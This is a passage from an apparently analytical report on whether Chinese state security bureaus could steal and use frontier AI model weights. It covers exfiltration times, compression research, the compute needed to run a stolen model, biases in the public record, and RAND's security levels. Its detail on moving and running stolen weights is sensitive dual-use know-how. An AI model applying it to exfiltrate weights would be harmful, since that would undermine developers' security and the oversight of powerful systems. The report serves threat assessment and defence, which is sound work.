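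Driving these researchers away could also help China. Mahmood himself counts talent among China's weaknesses in AI. If a researcher leaves an American developer for a Chinese one, the Chinese developer gains their know-how without any theft. Those who stay may be less willing to report a strange invitation if they expect to become suspects. That would be a loss, because the FBI caught Xu by taking over an employee's side of the conversation.

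Controls on access need not depend on nationality. Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for months, held an undisclosed post at another company and had someone else use his badge. A developer could watch for all three behaviors in any employee. It could also limit who can read the most valuable documents, and require anyone traveling abroad to take an empty laptop.

Such rules slow down research and subject all staff to more monitoring, and a rule that covered only trips to China would mainly burden people with family there. These rules would also do little to stop a researcher from explaining a training method from memory. Screening by nationality would not reliably stop that either, since anyone who knows the method can be paid to describe it.

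## Could a bureau copy a frontier model and make use of it?

Before a stolen model could benefit anyone in China, a thief would have to copy a very large file without anyone stopping the transfer. Someone would then need chips and engineers to run the model, and would have to use it before freely available models became as good. The indictments give some idea of how much data the bureaus' hackers can move. The best evidence on whether anyone in China could make use of a stolen model comes from studies of older technology thefts and from tests comparing Chinese models with American ones.

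### How long the copying would take

Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the calculation uses an open-weight model instead. The French company Mistral (2026) lists its open-weight Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. A closed model with as many parameters would take up the same storage space.

Mistral Large 4 has a "mixture-of-experts" design. It contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so about 5 per cent of its parameters (52 billion) are active at a time. This saves computing power but not storage, because successive tokens go to different sub-networks and a thief would need the whole file.

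At one byte per parameter the file is 1.05 terabytes, and at two bytes it is 2.1 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so the smaller file contains 8.4 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the transfer time:

| Steady speed | 1.05 terabytes | 2.1 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 19.4 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 47 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours |

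Transfer times grow in proportion to the model's size. Five trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 46 days to send at 10 megabits a second and 11 hours at a gigabit. A large data centre's own connections are usually much faster than that, so a thief is limited mainly by how much he can send before somebody notices.

### What the bureaus' hackers have already moved

The Justice Department alleges that the Tianjin bureau's hackers, APT10, stole "hundreds of gigabytes" in their campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. If that figure is literal, they took less data in the whole campaign than one copy of the 1.05-terabyte model contains.

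In the Guangdong case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Li and Dong took a larger total, "terabytes" of data, but from hundreds of victims over more than ten years. If they took 10 terabytes from 200 victims, the average would be 50 gigabytes per victim, about a twentieth of the model's size.

One theft from a single victim comes closer to the size of the model. In early 2018 hackers took 614 gigabytes, 58 per cent of the model's size, from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which does submarine research for the US Navy. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) reports that the stolen material included submarine communications data and information on a secretive project called Sea Dragon, and that the contractor kept it all on an unclassified network.

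According to SecurityWeek, the breaches took place in January and February. If the hackers spread the transfer evenly over those two months, they copied data at about one megabit a second. At that rate, copying the 1.05-terabyte model would take roughly 100 days. The hackers may have copied the data much faster, since neither article gives the length of the transfer.

The evidence linking this theft to a bureau is weak. Both articles repeat a Washington Post story in which unnamed officials blamed the MSS, and SecurityWeek adds that investigators pointed to a division of the ministry in Guangdong. Anonymous remarks to a newspaper are weaker evidence than the public statements behind most grade-three links. None of the nine cases clearly includes this theft.

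A hacker who stops halfway through copying a set of documents can still have thousands of useful pages, but half of a model's weights will not run as a working model. A thief therefore has to finish the transfer in one go or return for the missing weights before the developer changes the model.

The size of a model's weights alone would not prevent a theft. It makes them harder to disguise as normal traffic than a few documents, and it gives the developer hours or weeks to notice, but that time helps only if the developer watches or limits outgoing data. Size is also little obstacle to an employee who can connect a hard drive to the right machine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found with small models that compression could make weights considerably quicker to steal. It also examined three defences: making weights harder to compress,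 making them a moving target, and marking them so that a developer can trace a stolen copy.

### Why stolen designs did not quickly become engines

The Jiangsu bureau's hackers spent more than five years on turbofan technology, and there is no public measure of how much they helped China's engine makers. But there are good general reasons to expect stolen engineering data to produce results slowly.

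Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a weapon is cheaper and faster than inventing one only if the copier can build or buy the necessary industry without great difficulty and the inventor's knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions held before the First World War. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-made, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

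Modern weapons are much harder to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, any of which may interfere with others. In a turbofan engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre between a rotating part and its surroundings can affect whether the system works. A stolen drawing gives the correct dimension but not the alloys, machine tools or skilled workers needed to produce it every time.

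Some of the knowledge needed to copy a technology is not in the drawings. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) describes the US Navy's attempt to renew the warheads on its Trident missiles in the 1990s. The Navy needed a material code-named Fogbank, which American workers had made in the 1980s. Those workers had retired or moved on without leaving records, and the Navy spent $69 million and more than ten years learning to make it again. A thief who steals an organization's files may likewise lack knowledge that its workers never recorded.

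A country copying a technology also needs somewhere to test its version. The United States, for example, has a laboratory that exposes aircraft to extreme weather, and a country with stolen aircraft data would need something similar to find out why its own aircraft fails. The Soviet Union had blueprints of the Concorde, but according to one intelligence analyst, Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce it.

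In 2019, Gilli and Gilli thought China still could not make turbofans that were both powerful and reliable enough for its most advanced fighters. Comac's engine was for an airliner, and Chinese manufacturers may have improved since, so their assessment is only indirect evidence about what the Jiangsu thefts achieved.

Other scholars are less confident that complexity protects the inventor. Gilli and Gilli cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh later debated the article with Gilli and Gilli in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Lootability is the central question for AI because a model might be among the most lootable technologies.

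Gilli and Gilli think theft can still help, especially when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. The final stage of a project can be disproportionately expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. A stolen detail that solves a problem at that stage could help more than a complete set of drawings would help a beginner.

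### What East Germany gained from spying

The best measurement of what a country gains from industrial espionage comes from East Germany. Its security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In an early draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2016) counted 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. They used the keywords attached to each item to match it to an industry, then tested whether an East German industry gained on its West German competitors faster when the Stasi received more information related to that industry.

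They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were already catching up, so the economists looked separately at informants who were in place from the start and at cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting.

The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was half the West German level, for instance, it would have been about 43 per cent of that level without the spying. The gain was substantial but left East Germany far behind. Relatively few high-quality items of intelligence accounted for most of the benefit, and the industries closest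 to the West German level gained most.

According to the draft, East Germany's electronics industry would have fallen much further behind without espionage, at a time when Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries. But spying also tended to displace the country's own research. East Germany had copied more than a dozen foreign computers by 1970, and its leaders decided that decade to make the country a world leader in computers, but it never became one.

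China's AI developers resemble the industries that gained most. They are months behind the leaders, and American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. The finding about quality also means that the gigabytes listed in an indictment are a poor guide to the damage. A few pages explaining how a developer solved a training problem could be worth more to a competitor than terabytes of routine files.

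The comparison with the Stasi is weaker on how stolen material reaches those who can use it. The Stasi worked for a government that ran the country's industry, so its reports had an obvious route to the factories. A Chinese bureau would have to find a private company or state laboratory able to use what it had stolen.

### Running a stolen model

A model's weights are more like a finished engine than a drawing of one. A copy of the file is identical to the original, requires no special alloy, and performs just as well on suitable machines with the right software. Most of the obstacles that slowed the copying of engines therefore do not apply.

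The chips must have enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The 1.05-terabyte model would just fit, leaving 78 gigabytes for the conversations it is processing. A second server would provide more room for those. A bureau that wanted a copy for its own hackers and analysts might need only 16 chips, so few that export controls would hardly stop it from getting them.

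Serving the public is different, because running a model for millions of users takes thousands of chips. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The Federal Reserve analysis of high-end capacity implies a ratio of about five, so the ratio depends on which computing power is counted. Either way, a Chinese company that used its chips to offer a stolen model to the public would have fewer left for its own models.

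The thief would also need software. A weights file is a long list of numbers, and running it requires a description of how the numbers fit together, the table that turns text into tokens, and a program that performs the calculations efficiently. Chinese companies already write such programs for their own very large models. If hackers stole the weights without the code, a good team could probably work out much of what was missing, though this would take longer if the model was built for a developer's own custom chips.

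Secret use is also easier than commercial use because it is harder to detect. If a company sold access to a stolen model, the developer could query it and compare its answers with the original's, or look for a hidden mark. A bureau that used the model inside a closed network would run much less risk of exposure. Both the chips and the secrecy therefore favour an intelligence service that wants a model for its own work, which is also the most plausible buyer given the hacking record.

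### Building the next one

A thief can learn from a developer's weights how large the model is and how its parts connect, but not which data the developer used, in what order, or which experiments failed. He can train the stolen model further for a new task, and can also distil it without usage limits or the risk of losing an account. This would help with the next model, but he would still have to work out how to improve on the stolen one.

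Training know-how stays useful for longer than weights but takes more work to absorb. The code may run immediately on similar machines, unlike a turbine blade design, which still has to be manufactured. But a team also needs the judgement to tell when a training run is going wrong and what to change. Much of that judgement is unwritten, as was some of the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads.

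A large computing cluster is AI's equivalent of an aircraft test facility. Researchers use it to try out ideas before committing to a full training run. China's shortage of chips would slow this testing. It would also make records of failed experiments especially valuable, since each failure a Chinese team avoided would free chips for other work. Gilli and Gilli list avoiding the inventor's mistakes among the copier's main advantages.

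China has the people to use such records. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, that more of them are staying to work, and that DeepSeek built a strong model with relatively few chips. China's AI developers are therefore better placed to use stolen know-how than its engine makers were when the Jiangsu hacking began, but there are no figures for how many months of work a given set of training secrets would save them.

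### How far behind the alternatives are

The value of stolen weights is easier to estimate, because it depends mainly on how soon the thief could have had an equally good model legally. Epoch AI tracks this with an index that combines many tests of ability. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the frontier since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours puts the recent lag at six and a half months.

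The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. A bureau could also use open-weight models from other countries. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models in general have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers convert a difference in ability into time. The four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. Both figures can be right, because progress comes in steps. If a leading developer makes a big jump, a competitor that has only just matched the previous best model may be many points behind but only a few months late.

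The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes two ways to measure how far Chinese models lag. One compares a Chinese model with the nearest earlier US model that scores either above or below it, and the lag differs depending on which is used. The other, which he prefers, fits smooth lines to both countries' results. For someone deciding whether to steal a model, the wait for an equivalent matters most, and that wait also depends on when the next model is released.

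Some assessments suggest there is almost no gap left. *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (Business Today, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, according to which the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

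Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference between them means little. A lead of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage in everyday conversation, where many models are already good enough, but the advantage could be larger in difficult programming or research. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind. She thinks claims that China is catching up often rest on other Chinese strengths that matter little to frontier models.

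The gap also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber tests. For a bureau that wants a model to find software flaws, this result matters more than an average across all subjects.

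### How many months a stolen model would buy

As a simple estimate, a stolen model gives a bureau an advantage from the day it gets the copy running until the day it could use an equivalent model anyway. If an equivalent normally becomes available seven months after an American release, a copy running on release day gives the bureau a seven-month advantage. If theft and setup take until three months after release, the advantage is four months. A bureau that stole the model before release would gain extra time.

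| Lag behind the American release | Copy running two months before release | On release day | Three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight average in 2026; smallest Chinese gap since 2023) | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months (Chinese average since 2023) | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 14 months (largest Chinese gap since 2023) | 16 months | 14 months | 11 months |

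The thief's advantage could therefore be anywhere from one to 16 months. Based on the recent estimates of four to eight months, an advantage of about one to ten months is more likely. Most of the uncertainty comes from how early the thief gets the model. These figures assume that the copy works as well as the original, that the thief has enough chips, that Chinese developers keep up their present pace, and that a general measure of ability applies to the thief's purpose.

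The last assumption is doubtful for a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good within months, but Kimi K3's cyber results suggest that China could take longer to match Mythos at finding software flaws than in general ability. If so, a stolen copy of Mythos might give a bureau a longer lead than a stolen copy of a model on general sale, though nobody has published a figure in months for the lag in cyber skills alone.

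The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months, and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without distillation America's advantage in computing power would produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice the present one. If that is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would roughly double the useful life of a stolen model, giving a bureau more reason to steal one.

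A stolen copy would fall behind even during those months. If the frontier keeps advancing by 14 points a year, a copy that matched the best American model on release day would be about 7 points behind six months later. To keep up, a bureau would have to steal every new model or help Chinese companies learn to build their own.

A stolen model's output could remain useful after the model is out of date. A bureau that had a flaw-finding model for only four months could still collect flaws in widely used products and save them for later. But the developer's partners might be using the same model to find and fix those flaws, so the bureau would gain most from products that nobody else was checking.

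## Where do inferences from the record outrun the evidence?

The nine sets of charges are a skewed sample of the bureaus' work. Different kinds of operation are missing because they were never detected, never attributed or never made public, so the record is biased in more than one direction.

### Which hacks become public

Investigators catch careless hackers more easily than careful ones. The Justice Department alleges that the Tianjin group, APT10, used some of the same online facilities for several campaigns. It also says Yin Kecheng's group ran the servers for its Treasury hack through an account that it used for other hacking. Investigators can follow such links from one break-in to the next. A team that rents new servers for every campaign leaves fewer links, so the record probably understates the skill of the bureaus' best hackers.

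The record probably also overstates how often the bureaus succeed. Prosecutors build cases mainly around successful break-ins, because an attempt that a filter blocks does little damage and leaves little evidence.

Some operations are discovered, but nobody can say who was behind them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the origins of the hacking by QTFY, the contractor group whose tools the FBI seized in August 2026, stayed hidden for years. Lee expects attribution to get harder as hackers switch to Chinese AI models, because the companies that make those models do not report criminal use.

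Prosecutors have tied hackers to only six bureaus by name, although mainland China has 31 provinces and equivalent regions. The six do not include the bureaus of Beijing and Zhejiang, where much of China's AI industry is based, including Moonshot in Beijing and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. Those two bureaus may be missing only because their hackers are better hidden.

Victims also influence what becomes public. The U.S. Department of Justice credits "numerous victims" with helping the Hainan investigation, and it also credited victims with helping in the Guangdong case. A company that fears for its reputation has reason to stay quiet, so the record probably includes too few intrusions into such companies.

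Security companies also bias the record by choosing which attacks to report. *A tale of two cybers*, an academic study, examined 629 public reports that these companies issued between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 (13 per cent) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists. The researchers argue that the reports serve largely as advertising, so companies favour rich or famous victims, notorious attackers and unusual methods. In one campaign linked to the Russian group APT28, 21 per cent of the targets belonged to civil society, yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on the group mentioned such targets. AI developers are rich and famous, so this bias should make attacks on them more visible than attacks on dissidents.

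Finally, the record depends on when governments choose to accuse China publicly. In December 2025, NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Washington had dropped plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, a huge breach of telecoms companies. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) overstates the case in saying that the administration had not publicly responded to any of China's recent attacks on government agencies, since in March 2025 prosecutors had acted against Yin over the Treasury hack. But it also quotes Matt Pearl, of a Washington think tank, as saying that earlier administrations often toned down their criticism during trade talks. A year with few public accusations may therefore reflect diplomacy more than a change in the hacking.

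Several sets of charges in quick succession can also mislead, by suggesting that a bureau has become more active when the hacking may be years old. When the Justice Department announced the aviation charges in October 2018, an official noted that they were the third set against Jiangsu officers and their recruits since September. The hacking in the aviation case had ended more than three years earlier.

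### How old the hacking is

The table shows the number of calendar years between the last alleged hacking and the announcement of each set of charges. A zero means both happened in the same year. i-Soon and APT27 have separate rows here because their dates differ.

| Case | Charges made public | Years since first alleged hacking | Years since last alleged hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec | 2017 | 6 | 0 |
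| Jiangsu | 2018 | 8 | 3 |
| Tianjin | 2018 | 12 | 0 |
| Guangdong | 2020 | 11 | 0 |
| Chengdu 404 | 2020 | 6 | 0 |
| Hainan | 2021 | 10 | 3 |
| Hubei | 2024 | 14 | 0 |
| i-Soon | 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| APT27 | 2025 | 12 | 1 |
| Shanghai | 2025 | 5 | 4 |

The median delay is nine and a half years from the first alleged hacking, five and a half years from the middle of each campaign, and half a year from the last alleged hacking. These figures do not show how long investigators needed, because prosecutors usually charge a whole campaign at once and some campaigns lasted more than a decade.

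The lack of charges over a break-in at an AI developer is very weak evidence that no bureau has broken into one. Even the quickest case, Shanghai, took almost five and a half years from the first alleged break-in to the announcement of charges. If a bureau had broken into a developer in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, charges on that schedule would come in 2028.

Other announcements come much faster. The Treasury sanctioned Yin in January 2025, weeks after the hack on its own network ended. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on its Exchange email servers in March 2021, and the United States and its allies blamed the MSS for them four months later. The lack of an announcement from companies or sanctions officials is therefore somewhat more informative than the lack of an indictment.

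Since most of this hacking took place, contractors have begun selling ready-made tools and hackers have begun using AI agents. The Chinese army, a separate source of hacking, has also reorganized. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five army hackers over attacks on American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. China moved its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, then dissolved that force in April 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. The old cases may no longer show how the army and the ministry divide the work.

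In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop using hackers to steal American companies' secrets. CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets* reported in 2017 that experts generally thought the agreement had substantially reduced such theft. The later charges show that the theft continued, but they cannot show how much it fell, because we do not know what share of the hacking led to charges before or after the agreement.

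Axios reported that CISA, the U.S. agency behind many of the advisories, lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, though it was preparing to hire again. Fewer staff could mean fewer advisories even if the hacking continued at the same rate.

### What the courts have not tested

Defence lawyers have challenged almost none of the hacking charges. Xu Zewei, the only accused hacker in American custody, pleaded not guilty in April 2026 and insists that Italian police detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). Even if he is right, the indictment could still accurately describe what happened to the Texas university.

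Some parts of an indictment are more reliable than others. A victim can often confirm a break-in from its own computers. Identifying the hacker takes more inference, and establishing his purpose usually takes the most. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge upheld the theft convictions but not the espionage convictions, which depended on his purpose.

The value of stolen material does not by itself show that a state directed the theft, because valuable material attracts criminals too. In the Guangdong case, an FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice said the nature and value of the stolen material was "indicative of being state driven", but one of the two hackers demanded a ransom for stolen source code. An analyst who attributes a theft to the state because the material was valuable, then cites the same theft as evidence of what the state wants, is also reasoning in a circle.

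### Treating China as one actor

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, argues that distillation, theft and possible sabotage "should be viewed as a coordinated campaign". His examples include Chinese AI companies, a Jiangsu intelligence officer, Salt Typhoon and the hackers who emailed OpenAI's staff. These may all serve China's interests, but he presents no evidence that anyone coordinates them. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation claimed only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

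Mahmood also overstates individual cases. OpenAI called the group that emailed its staff a "suspected China-based" adversary, but he counts it among the groups in the Communist Party's network. He cites Salt Typhoon's spying on politicians as an example of industrial espionage. He writes that a jury convicted Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers, although neither offence Ding was charged with requires such collaboration.

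Even specialists can blur these distinctions. When prosecutors charged the three Boyusec men in 2017, an analyst told CyberScoop that these were the first indictments of Chinese intelligence officers, but the charges did not mention the MSS.

Contractors make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. The Record reports that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government as well as the MSS and the army, so an investigator who traces an attack to QTFY's tools has identified the supplier but not the customer. This difficulty is likely to last, because Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects Beijing to keep using privately run networks of hijacked devices because they are so useful. The stolen material does not reliably identify the customer either, since the U.S. Department of Justice says it was often "of no interest to the PRC government".

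Another error is to infer from the record that one team has all the bureaus' methods. The Guangdong bureau supplied a zero-day, the Jiangsu bureau recruited employees, and the Tianjin bureau's hackers got in through service providers. Nobody has documented a single team using all three methods. Preparing for such a team may still be sensible, because the ministry could pool its bureaus' skills for an important target.

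### Reading too much into a list of industries

The Justice Department's summary of the Tianjin case names 18 industries and technologies, from satellites to packaging. The hackers compromised the data of clients in 11 industries, including banking, packaging and mining, through a single service provider with offices in New York. The provider's customer list may explain much of the variety, so the variety alone doesn't show that the bureau wanted everything.

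A victim's industry can also be a poor guide to what the hackers were looking for. The Shanghai hackers' victims included an international law firm, so a count of victims by industry would suggest an interest in legal services. According to prosecutors, the hackers searched the firm's mailboxes for information about American policymakers and agencies, using terms such as "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong". These searches suggest an interest in politics and counterintelligence. Hackers who broke into an AI developer might likewise search its customers' conversations and ignore its models.

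### How much silence proves

There is still no public report of anyone stealing a frontier developer's weights. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to go unreported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that such a theft has occurred, and thinks a theft would have an 80 per cent chance of staying unreported. The lack of a report should then lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent.

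In 1,000 imaginary cases, there would be 200 thefts, of which 160 would go unreported. The analyst would hear nothing in those 160 cases or in the 800 without a theft. Hearing nothing would therefore lower the estimated chance of a theft only slightly, from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent (160 of 960).

If a theft had only a 30 per cent chance of staying unreported, 60 of the 860 cases without a report would be thefts, and the estimate would fall to about 7 per cent. In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *q* is the chance that a theft would stay unreported, the new estimate is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). The formula assumes that nobody reports a theft that did not happen.

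| Starting estimate | 95% chance of staying unreported | 80% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 23.1% |

The public learns of a theft only if it is both detected and disclosed, so the 30 per cent figure requires both steps to be very likely. If they are equally likely, each must have a chance of about 84 per cent for only 30 per cent of thefts to go unreported.

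There appear to be no reliable public estimates of either chance for AI developers. Individual cases suggest that victims often miss intruders. Foreign police told the French engine manufacturer about the malware on its systems, and an outside source alerted OpenAI to the emails sent to its staff. Hundreds of the hackers' web shells remained on American computers at the end of March 2021, even after Microsoft and others had released detection tools and fixes for the Exchange attacks. But copying weights requires a large transfer, which gives a watchful developer a better chance of noticing.

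The evidence on whether thefts would be disclosed is also mixed. Developers have published accounts of failed attacks and of customers misusing their models, but admitting that a theft had succeeded would harm them more. Mahmood cites press reports that AI companies discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. A security company that discovered a theft of weights would gain much publicity by announcing it, but might need its client's permission. Security companies also sell fuller reports privately, so their customers may know of incidents that the public does not.

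If a theft took place in the past two years, an 80 per cent chance that it would still be unreported seems more plausible than a 30 per cent chance. At 80 per cent, the absence of reports barely changes the starting estimate of whether a theft occurred, and that estimate depends on judgements about motive and ability that cannot be tested by the absence of reports.

Rumours add little evidence of theft. Mahmood cites interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI in which insiders joked that their company was China's leading AI laboratory because of all the spying on it. Some reportedly believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. Employees worried about weak security might well say such things even if nothing had been stolen.

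### How far to go beyond the documents

Mahmood goes beyond the public record and concludes that espionage campaigns against American AI companies are "no doubt underway". He reasons that AI developers hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and that Chinese intelligence officers have spent years pursuing less versatile technology. He cites an estimate that a single large training run cost as much as $400 million in 2024. Secrecy strengthens his argument, because the public record would look much the same if a competent operation were underway, and a developer that waited for an indictment before worrying might wait a decade.

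The hacking record is strong evidence that the bureaus want AI secrets and have tried to get them. Their hackers have attacked hundreds of organisations, many with far less to steal than the leading AI developers, so it would be odd if none of the hackers had targeted those developers. The record is much weaker evidence that the bureaus have stolen any model weights, because wanting the weights does not mean their hackers could get past the defences around them.

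The case for restraint draws on an older debate about cyberwar. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted a new kind of war waged through computer networks, and similar ideas dominated the field for almost two decades despite a shortage of data. In 2012 Thomas Rid argued that no act of cyberwar had ever occurred, only sabotage, espionage and subversion. *A tale of two cybers* cites Myriam Dunn Cavelty's finding that security companies exaggerated threats to sell products, and Lawson's work on exaggerated fears of "cyber doom". None of this research concerned the theft of AI models, but that subject also involves high stakes, few confirmed cases, and companies that profit from alarm.

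Assuming the worst can also increase the danger. Mahmood wants the United States to "go on offense" against China's campaign. He also thinks a more intense AI race could lead China to nationalise its AI industry, which might help the state coordinate theft and sabotage. If he is right about that, an American response to thefts that never happened could make actual theft more likely.

But inferring only what the published record shows can also mislead. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised many scholars and officials, partly because the company reports they relied on had focused on attacks against infrastructure and large-scale spying. The complaint about companies' commercial motives also applies less to indictments, since prosecutors sell no security products and may have to prove their claims in court. The most defensible position is to accept the inference about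 motive, treat attempts as likely, and leave open whether any succeeded.

### Common claims, graded

In the table below, "documented" means a public source with direct knowledge describes the specific event, even if no court has tested the account. A "reasonable inference" is more likely than not to be true, given the public evidence. "Speculation" may be true, but the evidence does not make it likely.

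| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MSS bureaus have directed hackers to steal foreign companies' technology | Documented | Prosecutors charged named officers in the Jiangsu and Hainan cases |
| A bureau's hackers broke into a machine learning laboratory | Documented | Prosecutors allege it in the Hubei case, but give no date and allege no theft |
| Chinese hackers tried to infect OpenAI employees' computers | Documented attempt; reasonable inference that the hackers were Chinese | OpenAI describes the emails but only suspects that the senders were in China |
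| At least one bureau wants frontier models or research | Reasonable inference | They would help the bureaus' own hackers, and the minister of state security takes such models seriously |
| A bureau has tried to break into a frontier developer | Reasonable inference | The bureaus' hackers have attacked hundreds of less valuable targets, but no public case links such an attempt to a bureau |
| A bureau has stolen a frontier model's weights | Speculation | No public evidence of such a theft exists, though a successful one could easily stay hidden |
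| The MSS runs Chinese companies' distillation campaigns | Speculation | American agencies allege only that the government was probably aware of them |
| Linwei Ding stole Google's secrets for Chinese intelligence | Speculation | The trial judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties |
| Frontier weights are safe because nobody has reported a theft | Speculation | Silence is weak evidence when many thefts would go unnoticed or undisclosed |

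## What security measures does the record justify?

A developer that thinks the bureaus have probably tried to break into frontier AI companies still has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. Security specialists usually discuss this using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which interviewed just over 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for it.

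### RAND's scale

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). A developer at SL3, for instance, could probably stop attacks in OC3 and below. The last column gives examples of what each level adds to the one before.

| Class | Typical attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching security level |
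|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 | Professional hacker after easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, hardware security keys |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3: approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of protection |
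| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state group | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| OC5 | A leading state's highest priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

The classes describe single operations, so the same bureau could run an OC2 attack on one company and an OC4 attack on another.

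The number of independent layers of protection doubles at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had an even chance of stopping an intruder, he would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent, and eight 0.4 per cent. This calculation works only if the layers are independent. If one stolen administrator's password opens four layers, they protect no better than a single layer.

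RAND is less confident about the top of the scale. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attacks, and in 2024 it thought nobody could build one yet. Its experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where the bureaus fall on it

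RAND places many of the world's leading state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies in OC4, and estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. A bureau's ordinary work therefore belongs in OC4. A ministry-wide effort to steal one particular model could be an OC5 operation.

Most of the documented operations look smaller than OC4 by size alone. Li and Dong were two men, and prosecutors charged four people in the Hainan case. i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times, but they worked on many victims. These groups are closer to the ten professionals of OC3, with some help that only a state can give, such as a zero-day from an officer and little risk of arrest at home. The Jiangsu campaign is the clearest OC4 case, because the bureau had hackers, travelling officers and employees it had recruited working on aviation for years.

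None of the nine cases is clearly an OC5 operation. This is only slightly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

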